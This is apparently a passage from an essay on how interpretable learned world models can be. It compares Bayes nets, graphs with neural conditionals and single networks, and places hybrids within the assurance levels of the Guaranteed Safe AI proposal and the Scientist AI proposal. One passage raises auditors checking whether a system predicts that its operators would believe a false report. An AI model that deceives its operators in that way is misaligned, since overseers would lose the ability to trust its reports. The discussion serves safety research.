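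The evidence for this includes a small network that researchers have fully reverse-engineered. It learned modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division, and it did this with Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that a Python program written this way would be much harder to follow than the obvious one-line version. The domain is about as simple as possible, so the difficulty came from the solution that training found. Byrnes answered that this case is atypical because the one-line version has no unlabelled parameters. He thought it fairer to compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to five million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names, where the Python would be easier to read, but not by much.

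Another objection was that networks have obscure properties of their own, such as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. 1a3orn agreed that the post had understated such difficulties, and said its main thesis was that much easier alternatives probably do not exist.

One critic thought this argument undermined itself, because if interpretability research can turn a network into a readable, high-level description, engineers could have built the readable version from the start. 1a3orn replied that a readable form can exist without being findable. Any network with ReLU activations is equivalent to some decision tree, perhaps an enormous one, but for many tasks no method that searches for trees directly would find it in a reasonable time. This seems right, and it also applies to Bayes nets. However, 1a3orn supported one structural measure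 that needs a graph with very few nodes, which was to train the world model and the value function separately so that neither training process changes the other.

### Moving the complexity into the arrows

Models with neural conditionals are a compromise that the exchange mostly did not consider. *Thick arrows* (2016) reports a similar idea from the cognitive scientists Josh Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, that the arrows in a Bayes net need to be "infinitely thick" because what happens along an arrow can be as complicated as a whole program. A neural conditional is a thick arrow whose program is learned, not written by a person.

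The arithmetic shows what thick arrows gain. Suppose three world models have about 11 billion parameters each. The first is a Bayes net with a billion nodes, each a single sigmoid unit with ten parents. The second has 1,000 nodes with ten parents each, and a network with 11 million weights computes each conditional. The third is one large network:

| Design | Nodes | Arrows | Numbers without names |
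|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes net with simple conditionals | 1 billion | 10 billion | 11 billion |
| Graph with neural conditionals | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 billion |
| Single network | 1 | 0 | 11 billion |

At one minute per name, a person would need more than 8,000 working years to check the names in the first model and 17 hours to check those in the second. A computer that follows 100 million arrows per second could find every node that is d-separated from a given node of the first graph in under two minutes, so an auditor could have a proof about a graph that is too large for anyone to read.

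Wentworth's problem is smaller in the second model because there are only 1,000 names to verify. But each name is harder to verify, since a node that stands for "people" or "vehicles" has to be a large vector, which can encode much that the name doesn't describe. Byrnes's count of unlabelled parameters is no better, with M equal to N, because the weights inside the conditionals have no names either. For 1a3orn, the second model would still be made of matrices, with the complexity of the domain divided among them.

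That complexity ends up inside the networks. In a graph with nodes for vehicle, weather and image, the fact that muddy tires look brown is encoded in the network that generates the image. Few auditors would mind that, but they might badly want to know whether the system predicts that its operators would believe a false report. Any useful world model has an arrow from what the system tells people to what they believe. The arrow shows only that their beliefs may depend on what they are told. How they depend on it is hidden in the 11 million weights of the network that represents the conditional distribution of those beliefs.

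How serious this is depends on what the networks do. A contributor to *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical language Stan, says that a hybrid model can be interpretable as a whole while its neural components remain black boxes, if people understand those components' properties and training well. In the contributor's example, a network replaced a numerically unstable estimator of galaxy mass in an astronomical model. Such a network has one narrow job, and a scientist can test how well it does it. xuan thinks readable models may lose accuracy on low-level visual patterns, but less on structure such as how the parts of a chair fit together. This suggests a similar division, in which neural conditionals would generate pixels and readable programs would handle objects and their parts. It is less clear which of the two should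 model human psychology.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "interpretable". Wentworth requires a tested link to the world, while one of his critics asked only for a model that people can reason about without running experiments on it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) that existing definitions give no way to test for interpretability or design for it. They propose four symmetries, conditions on what should stay the same, or change in step, when something else changes. They hypothesize that these are enough to define interpretable models as a subclass of probabilistic models. If so, an AGI's world model would not be interpretable just because it is probabilistic.

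### Where safety proposals would place a hybrid

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who include xuan under the name Tan Zhi-Xuan, propose that an AI system should come with a proof that it is safe. The proof needs a world model to predict what the system's actions would do, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks one against the other. A proof is no better than the world model it uses, so the paper ranks world models by how much assurance they could give:

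| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, or perhaps probabilistic programs, that human experts have fully audited |
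| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |

Dreamer's learned simulators belong at level 1. The ranking has no separate level for a hand-drawn graph with neural conditionals. Experts could audit the graph and check which inputs each network receives, but level 3 requires a full audit, including the conditionals. The model could reach level 3 only if each network were small enough for exhaustive testing or formal verification, or had so limited a role that its errors could not affect the proof. With 11 million weights per node, neither is likely. The ranking therefore depends more on what people have checked than on the model's form, which seems the right priority.

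*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly, so the system would not commit to one theory when several fit. The theories are the part that might be readable, while neural networks would do most of the answering. An auditor could therefore read a sound theory and still receive a wrong answer, just as an inference network can get the posterior of a correct model wrong. According to the paper, more computation should bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, but this is a claim about a limit and doesn't establish how close a given network is.

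Both proposals have led to funded work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up, and in 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the Scientist AI. Both papers are research plans, and neither reports a working world model that would test Byrnes's prediction about scale.

### What working models show about scale

The readable models are small. The anaesthesia benchmark that Monti and Cooper used has 37 named variables, and Johnson and colleagues' mouse model has 30 regimes, only some named. In one test on switching models, variational training could not recover even ten latent variables. Lake and colleagues' drawing programs covered characters from 50 alphabets and, given one example of each new character, made slightly fewer errors than people. That is a success for readable structure, but the researchers supplied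 the strokes and the ways to combine them, and gave the model recordings of people drawing.

Among the larger models, Dreamer 4 replaced the recurrent state of earlier Dreamer agents with a large transformer and kept less of the graph. The clearest guarantee in its design comes from the mask that hides the task from its frame predictions. A large model with a detailed graph may still be possible, but these results suggest that a developer who wants one will have to accept lower accuracy or spend years working on the structure.
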